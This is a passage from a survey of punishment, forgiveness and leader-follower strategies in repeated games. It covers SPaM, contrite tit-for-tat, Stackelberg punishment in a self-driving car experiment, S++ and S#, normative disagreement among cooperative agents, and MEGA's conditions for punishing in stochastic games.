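|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 | 2 + δ | 0 |
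| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

A gained 2 in round 2 and lost 3 in round 3, which more than repays its guilt. B earned 5 by defecting in round 3, but A was guilty at the time, so under the third case in the list of rules, B acquires no guilt and A has no reason to retaliate. Without this rule, B's guilt would also be 2 + δ, A would punish B in round 4, and they would take turns punishing each other like two tit-for-tat players.

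The players also lose only 2 during the repair, earning a combined 10 instead of 12 over rounds 2 and 3. Two generous tit-for-tat players with a forgiveness rate of 1/3 lose 3 on average, and two win-stay lose-shift players lose 5. The repair also compensates B, since each player ends up with 5 from the two rounds.

If A and B had both defected by mistake in the same round, each would have received 1, which is 2 less than if both had cooperated. Both would therefore be guiltless and cooperate again at once, whereas two tit-for-tat players would have gone on defecting.

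A player that keeps defecting cannot clear its guilt. After one round of mutual defection, its guilt falls from 2 + δ to δ and stays there until the player cooperates. In Crandall's simpler 2014 version, a player can clear its guilt while still defecting.

### Teacher values and follower values

The accounts determine when SPaM punishes. To choose an action, SPaM assigns each option two values. The teacher value measures whether the action gives the opponent the right incentive, and the follower value estimates what the action will earn SPaM.

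If the opponent is guiltless, SPaM's part of the target has a teacher value of 1 and every other action has −1. If the opponent is guilty, the teacher value of an action is

c − u − min(G, c − s)

Here c is the opponent's payoff at the current step of the target, u is the payoff SPaM expects the opponent to get if SPaM takes the action, G is the opponent's guilt, and s is the opponent's security level. SPaM estimates u from earlier rounds in which the opponent was guilty. The last term is the punishment SPaM aims for in this round. It never exceeds the opponent's guilt or the amount by which one round of punishment is guaranteed to reduce the opponent's payoff.

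In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that has just defected has a guilt of 2 + δ, so the last term is 2. If SPaM defects, the opponent gets either 0 or 1, so the teacher value of defecting is at least 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. If SPaM cooperates, the opponent gets at least 3, so the teacher value of cooperating is at most 3 − 3 − 2 = −2.

SPaM then limits its choice to actions whose teacher value is at least zero, or to the action with the highest teacher value if none qualifies. Among these it usually picks the one with the highest follower value, so if several actions punish the opponent enough, it takes the one that reduces its own payoff least. In the experiments it followed this procedure in 90% of rounds. It took the action with the highest follower value, whatever its teacher value, in 8% of rounds and a random action in 2%.

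These exceptions amount to a small forgiveness rate. With two actions and no other errors, SPaM spares a guilty opponent in at most 9% of punishment rounds. If 5% of its moves also come out wrong, the figure rises to about 13%, still well below the limit of 1/3 for the prisoner's dilemma.

### Tests with learning opponents

Crandall and Goodrich paired SPaM with itself and with two learners. The first was a version of fictitious play, which predicts the opponent's next action from how often the opponent has taken each action. Their version conditioned its predictions on both players' last actions and looked one round further ahead than usual. It also supplied SPaM's own follower values. The second learner, WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast"), adjusts its action probabilities slowly when it is doing well and quickly when doing badly. Each player took the opposite of its intended action 5% of the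 time, and the results are averages over 50 trials.

In the prisoner's dilemma, SPaM got all three opponents to cooperate and averaged nearly 3 per round. In a version of chicken where mutual cooperation gives each player 4, it averaged nearly 4. SPaM scored higher than fictitious play and WoLF-PHC against every opponent in both games. Two ordinary tit-for-tat players with the same error rate would average 2.25 in the prisoner's dilemma in the long run, so the errors did not draw SPaM into long cycles of punishment.

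The third game, the "tricky game", was harder:

| | Column plays a | Column plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row plays b** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

The target is for row to play a and column b, which pays row 3 and column 2. Column can gain 1 by switching to a, which makes its guilt 1 + δ. Row punishes by playing b. If column then goes back to complying, it gets 1 instead of 2, which leaves a guilt of δ, so row has to punish it again. Neither learner remembered more than the previous round, and Crandall and Goodrich report that the learners could not perceive some of these punishments. SPaM still did better than both learners in either role, but not as well as it would have against opponents with longer memories.

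In other games, SPaM needs less punishment than Godfather++. In battle of the sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, Godfather++ punishes for three rounds. SPaM typically doesn't punish at all, though it sometimes punishes for one or two rounds. A player that departs from the target in this game usually fails to coordinate and gets less than it would have by complying, so it acquires no guilt.

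The tests did not include Godfather or Godfather++, so they cannot separate the benefit of the guilt account from the benefit of having a leader at all.

### Opponents that cannot repay

SPaM does less well against opponents that never adapt, as Crandall and Goodrich acknowledge. Suppose the opponent always defects in their version of chicken, where mutual defection gives both players 0 and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 2. The opponent's guilt never clears, so SPaM keeps punishing and gets 0 in most rounds. Occasional exceptions raise its average to about 0.18, but it would get 2 per round by always cooperating.

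Crandall and Goodrich considered having SPaM depart from its usual procedure more often when an opponent does not respond to punishment. They had not found a way to do this without lowering SPaM's payoff against opponents that respond slowly.

A different problem arises when the opponent retaliates without tracking whether a defection was justified. If SPaM defects by mistake against tit-for-tat, it accepts one round of punishment and both then cooperate. But if tit-for-tat makes the mistake, SPaM punishes it in the next round, and tit-for-tat copies that defection one round later. SPaM is guiltless at that point, so it treats the copy as a new offence. The two then take turns defecting until an error or one of SPaM's exceptions breaks the pattern. The rule about justified punishment can prevent a cycle only if the punished player also follows it.

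An earlier version of SPaM, without the guilt account, had similar trouble. In *Establishing Reputation Using Social Commitment in Repeated Games*, Crandall and Goodrich tested it in a prisoner's dilemma in which players moved across a grid and mutual cooperation paid 24. Against tit-for-tat, it generally learned to cooperate but sometimes fell into alternating or mutual defection, and it averaged about 21.2. They attributed this to SPaM's exploration and to its assumption that opponents reveal their intentions by how they move, which tit-for-tat largely ignored.

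Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011), in *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*, criticize the idea of guilt because they think it has little scientific basis, it is often unclear whether an opponent should remain guilty, and the resulting behaviour is hard for an opponent to predict. This criticism seems too harsh for the prisoner's dilemma, where a player that defects and then cooperates can expect one round of punishment. It is more convincing in the tricky game, where the small amount δ decides whether a second round of punishment follows. Knobbout and Vreeswijk propose separating the roles in time, with a strategy that leads first and switches to following if leading does not earn close to the best possible payoff.

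Crandall's 2014 design also lets a player switch to following if leading fails, although some strategies work well only after many rounds of consistent use. The player chooses from a set of ready-made strategies, which in the prisoner's dilemma contains four leaders and eight followers. The set includes only leaders whose opponent can find the best response by remembering a single round.

These later leaders track only the opponent's guilt, so they have no rule for justified punishment. If two of them aim for mutual cooperation, a single mistake would lead them to take turns punishing each other forever, as tit-for-tat players do, unless one switched strategy or made another mistake.

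### Contrite tit-for-tat

The economist Robert Sugden had proposed a simpler form of the same idea in 1986. In his contrite tit-for-tat, each player has a standing, which is either good or bad. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, set out the rules:

- A player that cooperates is in good standing afterwards.
- A player that defects is in good standing afterwards only if it was already in good standing and its opponent was not.
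- Contrite tit-for-tat cooperates unless it is in good standing and its opponent is in bad standing.

After one mistaken defection, two contrite players make the same moves as the two SPaM players above. But standing does not depend on payoffs. Any unjustified defection puts a player in bad standing and any cooperative move restores it, which suits the prisoner's dilemma. SPaM keeps an account of payoffs, so in games like the tricky game it can punish for a second round, and it can ignore deviations that left the deviator worse off.

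Sugden showed that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable when moves sometimes go wrong, because any departure from the rule earns less against a contrite player than following it does. It can also invade a population of constant defectors as easily as tit-for-tat can. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations that began with constant defection, with new strategies appearing at random. The strategies could take both players' standings into account, and 0.1% of moves went wrong. When the payoff was 5.5 for defecting against a cooperator and 3, 1 and 0 for the other outcomes, 79 of 100 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it. When the 5.5 was lowered to 3.5, 71 runs did.

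All of this depends on both players agreeing about who made the mistake. Suppose both cooperate in round 2, but B mistakenly believes that A defected:

| Round | Player A | Player B | In bad standing, according to A | In bad standing, according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | nobody | A |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | B | nobody |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | nobody | A |
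| 5 | cooperates | defects | B | nobody |

Each player considers its own defections justified and the other's unprovoked, so the cycle continues. The players average 2.5 points per round, the same as tit-for-tat players after a mistaken move. SPaM players' accounts diverge in the same way if one player misreads an action.

Strategies that do not assign blame are less vulnerable to this. Boerlijst and colleagues show that two win-stay lose-shift players soon cooperate again after a misperception. Probabilistic forgiveness also ends the cycle, because forgiving at random does not depend on who started it. Boerlijst and colleagues also propose Prudent Pavlov, a strategy that replaces standing with a simpler record and recovers from both mistaken moves and misperceptions.

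### Stackelberg punishment

SPaM learns from experience which punishment lowers its own payoff least. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) compute this punishment in advance. They set a cap θ on the follower's payoff, and the leader chooses the strategy that maximizes its own payoff while keeping the follower at or below θ, assuming that the follower plays a best response. They call this a Stackelberg punishment. With no cap, it is the ordinary Stackelberg strategy of a leader that commits first.

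If players take turns and the game forms a tree, an existing algorithm for Stackelberg strategies can compute the punishment with only one change, and its running time grows no faster with the size of the tree than before. If players move simultaneously, or chance affects the outcome of their moves, computing the punishment is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Cooper and colleagues tested the idea in an online game in which a person and a virtual self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and received 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to cross. In the control group, the self-driving car always backed off to avoid a collision, so participants could force their way across. In the other group, the car punished such bullying in the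 next round by driving onto the bridge and blocking it for about 18 seconds, with θ set at 2 cents. The harshest possible punishment, blocking the bridge indefinitely, would also have kept the car from reaching its own goal.

About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. Of the rest, most of the 31 who faced punishment stopped after a few rounds, while the 16 in the control group bullied the car many more times. In a survey afterwards, 73% of the punished group described their own driving as fair, compared with 32% of the control group.

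The car also honked while a participant was bullying it and throughout each round of punishment. Cooper and colleagues found, anecdotally, that without the horn people did not understand why the car behaved that way. Even people may therefore need help connecting a punishment to its cause when it comes one round late. The control car did not punish or use the horn to announce punishment, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the punishment from that of the horn, although participants' comments suggest that the punishment mattered more.

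### Limited retaliation when the end is known

*Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players* (Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour, 2026) analyses fixed-length punishments in a game with a known last round, where full cooperation cannot be an exact equilibrium. The players cooperate until one of them deviates, then both defect for m rounds and return to cooperation. After a second deviation by either player, both defect until the game ends.

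Two conditions limit m. The deviator must not come out ahead over the deviation and the punishment together, and the other player must prefer resuming cooperation to defecting as soon as the punishment ends. Suppose the game has N rounds, the deviation happens in round t, and both players have the same payoffs and do not discount. With T, R and P as before, the conditions are

(T − R)/(R − P) ≤ m ≤ N − t − 1 − (T − R)/(R − P)

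The minimum number of punishment rounds is the deviator's gain divided by what it loses in each round of mutual defection, which is the same logic as in the guilt account. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one round is enough. A 20-round game has time for that round only if the deviation happens by round 17. After a later deviation, the players defect until the end.

Deterring impatient players takes longer punishments. In one example, mutual cooperation gives each player 10, mutual defection gives each 3, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 15. Deterring a player with a discount factor of 0.9 takes at least one round of punishment, and deterring one with a discount factor of 0.45 takes at least three. Parilina and colleagues prove that the strategies form an approximate equilibrium. A player can still gain by defecting in the last round, but in this example the gain is at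 most 0.675 when discounted to the start of the game.

Limited retaliation reduces the pair's total payoff more than SPaM's repayment does, because both players defect during the punishment. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and one round of punishment, the deviator gets 5 and then 1, while the other player gets 0 and then 1. Their combined payoff is 5 less than under steady cooperation, and the other player is not compensated for the deviation.

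Limited retaliation also forgives only once. If each player makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, two or more mistakes occur in about 6% of 20-round games but in about 60% of 100-round games. A contrite player or SPaM would make amends after each mistake, but under limited retaliation the second mistake ends cooperation for the rest of the game.

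## Two leaders who want different outcomes

SPaM's guilt account works only if both players agree on what each should be doing. When two leaders have different target outcomes, each can follow its own rule perfectly and still deviate from the other's target. They then punish each other even though neither has made a mistake, and forgiveness does not end the cycle. To end it, one leader has to give way or both have to settle on a different outcome.

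### Battle of the sexes

The standard example is battle of the sexes, named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Knobbout and Vreeswijk use these payoffs:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Each player's security level is 0.75. Row can guarantee itself this expected payoff by playing top with probability 1/4, and column can hold row to it by playing left with probability 1/4. Both (3, 1) and (1, 3) give each player more than its security level, so a Godfather could target either.

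Suppose row is a Godfather that wants top and left, while column is a Godfather that wants bottom and right. In the first round row plays top, column plays right, and both get 0. Each has now deviated from the other's target, so both punish. Row plays top with probability 3/4 and column plays right with probability 3/4. They land on each of the two good outcomes with probability 3/16, so each expects

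3/16 × 3 + 3/16 × 1 = 0.75

A player that conceded, by always playing its part of the other's target, would get 1.

The long-run average is even lower than 0.75. If column happens to play left while punishing, row treats this as compliance and plays top in the next round, but by then column has probably gone back to right. Over a long game, row plays top in 80% of rounds, column plays right equally often, and both average 0.64.

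Holding out can still look worthwhile. A player who holds out earns 0.36 less per round than one who concedes, but gets 3 per round instead of 1 if the other player concedes first. In a game of 1,000 rounds, holding out for the first 100 loses 36 points. If the opponent then concedes, the player who held out gains 1,800 points over the other 900 rounds. Both players face the same calculation, so both may hold out for a long time. If they concede at the same moment, row plays bottom while column plays left, and both get 0 again.

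### Why forgiveness makes it worse

When row forgives, it plays top, which is the very action that column's rule treats as a deviation. A punishing row player at least plays bottom a quarter of the time. If both leaders forgive with probability f, their average payoffs are:

| Forgiveness rate f | Average payoff of each leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.49 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 |

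These figures follow from the rules and the payoff table. Two leaders that forgive everything play top and right forever, as two Bullies would. In the prisoner's dilemma, forgiveness restores cooperation because both players have the same target.

The players could alternate between the two good outcomes and average 2 each. Godfather++ and SPaM would both aim for this, since alternating maximizes the product of the players' advantages over their security levels (1.56, compared with 0.56 for either favourite outcome). Two leaders that choose their targets by this rule only have to agree on who goes first, but leaders designed by different people may use different rules.

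### Leading first, then following

An obvious alternative is to stop leading when it isn't working. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed an algorithm called MetaStrategy that does this in four steps:

1. It plays a version of Bully that can randomize, for a fixed number of rounds.
2. For a second fixed period, it checks whether its recent average payoff is close to what Bully should earn. In each round in which it falls short, it switches with probability p to a best response to the opponent's past play.
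3. It then chooses a strategy for the rest of the game. If the opponent's behaviour has not changed over time, it plays a best response to that behaviour. If the opponent has changed and Bully is earning its target, it stays with Bully. Otherwise it keeps adjusting to the opponent's recent play.
4. If its average later drops below its security level, it switches to the strategy that guarantees that level.

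When two copies play battle of the sexes, both start by insisting on their favourite outcome and get 0. The switch in the second step is random, so they need not give up at the same time. If p is 0.01, the chance that both first give up in the same round is only about 0.5%. After one gives up, the other may still do so before its own average has recovered, which is a reason to keep p small.

Powers and Shoham ran games of 200,000 rounds and compared payoffs over the last 20,000. MetaStrategy did best against every opponent except itself. The randomizing Bully did better against MetaStrategy, because MetaStrategy always gives way to it and loses the better outcome in games like chicken. But when each algorithm played a copy of itself, MetaStrategy came a close second and the two versions of Bully finished near the bottom.

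A later algorithm, Manipulator, leads with a version of Godfather that randomizes instead. In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham had it choose a target that an opponent cannot exploit by deviating in one round and complying in the next, which was a weakness of the original Godfather. If leading fails, Manipulator learns a best response to an opponent that reacts to the last few rounds. It had the highest payoff in nearly every type of game, but plain Godfather beat it in the prisoner's dilemma and in hawk and dove, a game much like chicken. Powers and Shoham explain that Godfather's signal was clearer and that it gave opponents longer to adapt. The same persistence hurt it in games where adapting to the opponent was essential.

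Guaranteeing oneself the security level has a drawback, because a leader that knows its opponent does this has reason to hold out. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2006), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, point out that if a player in chicken is known to have this guarantee, its opponent's best strategy is never to yield. The same argument applies to battle of the sexes. If row always plays top, column can average 0.75 only by playing left in at least three quarters of rounds, which gives row at least 2.25, compared with 2 from taking turns.

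### Knobbout and Vreeswijk's switching test

Knobbout and Vreeswijk tried to define precisely when a player should give up leading. Their algorithm plays Bully's action in every round for an initial period, whose length depends on the opponent's expected learning speed. After that, it continues only while its average payoff since the start of the game stays within ε of Bully's target. Once the average falls below that range, it switches permanently to AWESOME, an existing learning algorithm that finds a best response to any opponent whose behaviour doesn't change.

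The length of the initial period also depends on the game. In battle of the sexes, if the column player answers top with left in 90% of rounds, it earns 0.9, which is 0.1 short of its best payoff against top, while the row player earns 2.7, which is 0.3 short of its own best. A leader with ε = 0.3 therefore has to give the opponent time to get within 0.1 of its best-response payoff.

Knobbout and Vreeswijk proved that the leader gets within ε of its target with high probability against any opponent that learns a best response to a constant action reasonably fast. They also proved that two copies of the algorithm converge to a Nash equilibrium if ε is small enough. The results cover games in which Bully's target is at least as high as the lowest payoff an opponent could force on the leader by sticking to one action. This includes battle of the sexes, where the target is 3 and that lowest payoff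 is 1, but excludes matching pennies, a game of pure conflict in which a predictable leader loses every round.

Convergence to an equilibrium is a weak guarantee here, because battle of the sexes has a third Nash equilibrium in which each player gets only 0.75. In it, row plays top and column plays right, each with probability 3/4, just as two Godfathers do when they punish each other. The proof does not rule out this equilibrium for two copies that both give up leading.

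The test is also slow to detect success. Suppose both players insist for 100 rounds and earn nothing, and then one concedes for good. With ε = 0.3, the other player's average payoff since the start reaches 2.7 only in round 1,000. If that player's initial period ends sooner, it will stop leading even though it now earns 3 every round.

### Choosing among leaders and followers

S++, Crandall's 2014 design with its set of ready-made leaders and followers, does not commit to one role at a time. Before the game starts, it estimates the potential of each strategy, meaning the highest average payoff it can reasonably expect from it. It also keeps an aspiration level, α, which starts at the highest potential in the set. After following a strategy for m rounds with an average payoff of R, it updates the aspiration level:

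α ← λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)R

Crandall set λ to 0.99. S++ normally considers only strategies whose potential is at least α. It keeps its current strategy if that strategy yields at least α, and otherwise it may choose another at random.

In a simplified calculation for battle of the sexes, two players that both insist on their favourite outcome start with α = 3 and earn 0, so α falls by 1% per round. After 41 rounds it drops below 2, and strategies that take turns become eligible. Conceding is worth only 1 and does not become eligible until round 110. Both players therefore reach the point of trying a compromise at the same time, well before either concedes.

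Crandall tested S++ against seven other algorithms in 50 random games with three actions per player. Godfather was among the best over the first 100 rounds, but after 1,000 rounds S++ was ahead of every algorithm except another of Crandall's, which did about as well. In further tournaments where the players had inaccurate estimates of each other's payoffs, Godfather, Bully and two versions of Manipulator did much worse, while S++ was barely affected. A leader with one target does badly if it misjudges what its opponent will accept. Crandall argues for evaluating several strategies in parallel, rather than trying them one after another as Powers and Shoham or Knobbout and Vreeswijk do.

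A much larger comparison followed. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with Machines*, ranked 25 algorithms across 144 types of two-player games with two actions each. They used six measures of performance and games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Some of the results were:

| Algorithm | Best rank | Mean rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Manipulator | 2 | 3.7 | 8 |
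| Bully | 1 | 4.8 | 20 |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 8.1 | 16 |
| Manipulator, leading as Godfather | 7 | 14.2 | 21 |
| Q-learning | 4 | 14.4 | 20 |
| Godfather | 8 | 15.3 | 23 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 9 | 17.6 | 25 |
| Random play | 23 | 24.4 | 25 |

Crandall and colleagues describe their Godfather strategy as a generalized form of generous tit-for-tat. Its ranking by average payoff fell from 11th in the shortest games to 22nd in the longest, because it never adapts to its opponent. Bully rose from third to first as the games got longer, since learners eventually give way to it. But Bully's worst-case ranking fell from 7th to 20th, because it keeps insisting even when its opponent won't concede.

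In chicken, the role S++ ended up in depended on its opponent. It first tried to bully a copy of itself and switched to cooperative strategies when that failed. Against Bully, it learned to give way.

### Talking instead of punishing

S++ cooperated with people only about as often as people cooperated with each other, which was not very often. Crandall and colleagues thought communication was missing. They built S#, a version of S++ that can send and receive messages from a fixed list, such as proposals, threats and praise. S# favors strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal. Two leaders can then state their targets directly instead of having to infer each other's from a series of punishments.

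In three studies, 220 participants played 472 games. In the last study, 66 people played chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns, without being told whether they were paired with another person or with S#. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. Pairs of S# players did better than pairs of people. S# rarely abandoned cooperation once it was established and usually did what it said it would, whereas many participants broke off cooperation or broke their word. S# also made more threats and gave less praise than people did.

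Communication has had mixed effects on language models in battle of the sexes. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that Llama 4 agents playing in English and Arabic often did slightly better without it, especially in one-shot games. Models have differed widely in how well they coordinate. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option against a partner that alternated between the two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4 could predict the alternation when asked. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), two copies of Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination by the end of the game, while copies of Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

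### Different standards of fairness

In the symmetric version of battle of the sexes, taking turns or tossing a coin is an obvious compromise. An asymmetric version is harder:

| | Column plays Bach | Column plays Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Playing Bach gives the highest total payoff, 5. Playing Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the highest payoff, 2. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives the players expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. Each outcome follows from a reasonable and impartial principle, so two players can both try to be fair and still fail to coordinate.

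In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when agents trained by different designers on different principles meet. One of their algorithms was a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which learns both a cooperative and a punishing way to play. Its standard was to maximize either the total payoff or the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

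In the game above, agents with different standards failed to coordinate, but the algorithm did not count this as defection. Punishment did occur in a second game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. The agents must step on a cooperation coin together to collect it, which benefits one more than the other. Each agent can also collect a disagreement coin of its own colour by itself. The total payoff is highest if they collect only cooperation coins. Under the second standard, the disadvantaged agent may sometimes take its disagreement coin to even out the payoffs. An agent that follows the first standard treats this as defection and punishes it.

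Stastny and colleagues scored each pairing on a scale where 0 means that cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two standards:

| First agent accepts | Second agent accepts total payoff only | Second agent accepts equality only | Second agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

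The two standards clashed badly in one arrangement, scoring 0.12, but worked well together in the other, scoring 0.92. This is probably because they conflict only when the disadvantaged agent is the one that cares about equality. If the advantaged agent cares about equality instead, it is willing to tolerate something that its partner never does.

Stastny and colleagues call the agents in the last row and column norm-adaptive. Each has a set of acceptable standards and starts with one of them. When its opponent departs from that standard, the agent checks whether the opponent's behaviour fits another standard in the set. If it does, the agent chooses again at random from the set. Otherwise, it punishes the opponent. In the arrangement that scored 0.12, making the first agent adaptive raised the score to 0.91, and making the second adaptive raised it to 0.69.

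A norm-adaptive agent's tolerance is more selective than random forgiveness. A forgiving leader overlooks a deviation but keeps aiming for the same outcome, whereas a norm-adaptive agent can aim for a different one. The norm-adaptive agent still fails against an opponent whose standards do not overlap with its own.

### The price of accepting another standard

An agent that accepts several standards can be exploited by one that accepts only its favourite. If row in the Bach and Stravinsky game accepts either outcome and column accepts only Stravinsky, they will end up at Stravinsky, where row gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get at Bach, and column gets 2 instead of 1. Designers who expect other agents to be flexible therefore have a reason to make their own inflexible, but two inflexible agents may get nothing.

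Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is inherent in the problem. In the symmetric battle of the sexes, suppose column's strategy is part of an equilibrium in which both players play column's favourite outcome. Row's best response is to comply, so it can earn at most 1 against this opponent. The same applies to column if row insists on its own favourite. A strategy flexible enough to reach good outcomes against many kinds of opponent is no longer a best response in its own equilibrium, and an opponent can exploit it. This limit remains even if the players can communicate.

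Inflexible agents can also do much worse than the limit. Stastny and colleagues prove that if two agents with incompatible standards respond to the first deviation with permanent punishment, each can end up with no more than the payoff the other could hold it to by always playing one action. In the Bach and Stravinsky game, the row player punishes by playing Bach forever and the column player by playing Stravinsky forever, so both get 0. Each player's punishment is also the action it wanted to play in the first place, so an observer could not tell whether it was punishing or being stubborn.

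*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI negotiators could make commitments to each other based on shared values, and raises the problem of how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to act on principle. This problem involves the same trade-off, because a norm-adaptive agent concedes to any opponent that convincingly appears to follow an acceptable standard.

Two leaders can also escape the cycle by agreeing in advance who gives way during a conflict. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) studies learning agents that make proposals and can veto each other's. During a punishment, one agent keeps making demanding proposals and is ready to veto the other's, while the other makes modest proposals and accepts the demanding ones. The agent that holds the threat then loses nothing by punishing, and the two never block each other. Learning agents did not reliably find this arrangement. Up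 to 52% of trained pairs partly matched it, but in one setting where the game was very likely to continue, none of the 75 matching pairs passed the full set of checks. Repeated disputes made some agents more accommodating. After 100 disputes, they would use a punishing veto in 18.6% of cases, compared with 38.8% for similar agents without that history. This difference largely disappeared when the agents began with optimistic estimates of their payoffs.

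## Deciding when to punish in games with many states

Leaders that agree on a target outcome still have to recognize when someone departs from it. This is harder when cooperating takes a long series of moves, there are several good ways to do it, and chance affects the results. A leader that waits for proof of harm avoids needless conflicts but gives its opponent time to exploit it.

### Stochastic games

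A stochastic game has a set of states, each with its own actions and payoffs. The players' actions determine their immediate payoffs and, together with chance, the next state. In a repeated stochastic game, each round starts in the same state and lasts many moves, until it reaches a final state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Cooperating in these games therefore means following a whole policy rather than choosing a single action.

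Crandall's example is a microgrid, in which two households share a limited electricity supply. A round is one day, and each of the 2,033 states consists of the hour, the stored electricity and the tasks each household could run at that time. Household 1 can run a task worth 20.2 points in the last hour of the day, but only if household 2 gives up a task worth 5.7 points an hour earlier. Household 2 can run a task worth 22.2 points early in the morning, but only if household 1 postpones one of its own tasks until hour 6 or later. Running that postponed task therefore harms household 2 at hour 5 but not at hour 7.

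The long delays also make punishment hard to recognize. If household 2 takes the electricity in the evening, household 1 can retaliate the next morning by running its own task too early. A learner like Q0, whose policy depends only on the current state, cannot connect the two events. Crandall paired each of two such learners with a copy of itself, and in both pairs neither household got to run its most valuable task.

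### Crandall's conditions for punishing

MEGA, Crandall's method for these games, reduces the huge number of possible policies to a small set of leaders and followers. A separate algorithm such as S++ then learns which to use. MEGA finds targets for the leaders by computing policies that maximize different weighted sums of the two players' payoffs. It forms up to five leaders, including one that aims for the egalitarian outcome, where the worse-off player gets as much as possible.

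A MEGA leader starts punishing only if the opponent has deviated from the target and two further conditions hold. Let V(x) be the payoff the leader expects from state x until the end of the round if both players follow the target. Suppose the last move took the game from state x to state y and paid the leader r. The first condition is

r + V(y) < V(x)

This means that the move left the leader with less than it could expect before. The second condition is

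(leader's payoff so far in this round) + V(y) < α

Here α is the payoff per round that the leader has come to expect. It starts at the leader's payoff in the egalitarian outcome. After a round with total payoff R, it becomes λα + (1 − λ)R, where λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a leader expects 36.8 points from a day in the microgrid, has earned 10 so far, and α is 33. The opponent then runs a task outside the target. If the leader still expects 26.8 from the rest of the day, the first condition fails and it does nothing. If it expects 26, it has lost 0.8, but its expected total is 36, still above α, so the second condition fails. If the deviation makes it lose the task worth 20.2, its expected total falls to 16.6 and it punishes.

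The leader decides whether to punish based on its own loss. Once it starts punishing, it holds the opponent to its security level for the rest of the round, and continues in later rounds until the opponent has earned at least a small amount δ less than it would have without deviating.

This leniency can sometimes eliminate cycles of unnecessary punishment. Crandall also justifies it by noting that the opponent's payoffs are often uncertain and that chance can affect both payoffs and states. The second condition also makes a leader more lenient the longer a conflict lasts, because α follows the leader's actual payoffs. With λ at 0.99, 50 days of conflict at 10 points a day would lower α from 33 to about 24, so the leader would overlook deviations it would have punished at the start.

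Crandall compared ten algorithms in the microgrid, a stochastic version of the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players take turns choosing blocks. Each pair played 500 rounds, and he averaged 25 trials. Five of the algorithms had these average payoffs:

| Algorithm | Microgrid | Prisoner's dilemma | Block game |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA with S++ | 24.43 | 11.90 | 23.21 |
| CFR | 21.19 | 9.75 | 20.83 |
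| FolkEgal | 19.35 | 10.07 | 15.98 |
| Bully | 12.08 | 9.30 | 17.60 |
| Bouncer | 9.53 | 10.82 | 10.99 |

CFR, a learning method best known from poker, scored highest over the first 50 rounds in every game because it settled quickly on short-sighted outcomes. FolkEgal always leads towards the egalitarian outcome. It earned slightly more than MEGA when each played a copy of itself (33.3 against 32.2 in the microgrid), but it did badly against opponents that would not follow. Bouncer is for opponents that cannot perceive punishment. It anticipates deviations and tries to make them unprofitable by keeping the two players' payoffs as equal as possible, rather than retaliating afterwards. It came second in the prisoner's dilemma, but it ignores its own payoff and did poorly in the other games.

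These 2015 results are out of date as a ranking of algorithms. They also do not show how much the two conditions helped, because Crandall did not test leaders that punished every deviation.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) tested that question directly in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. Their agents were neural networks that played a single long game with an unknown partner, so a leader could not wait for the next round to retaliate. Before the game, each agent learned two policies by playing against itself. For the cooperative policy, both players maximized the sum of their payoffs, and for the defecting policy, each maximized its own payoff.

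The strategy, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), then switches between the two policies:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
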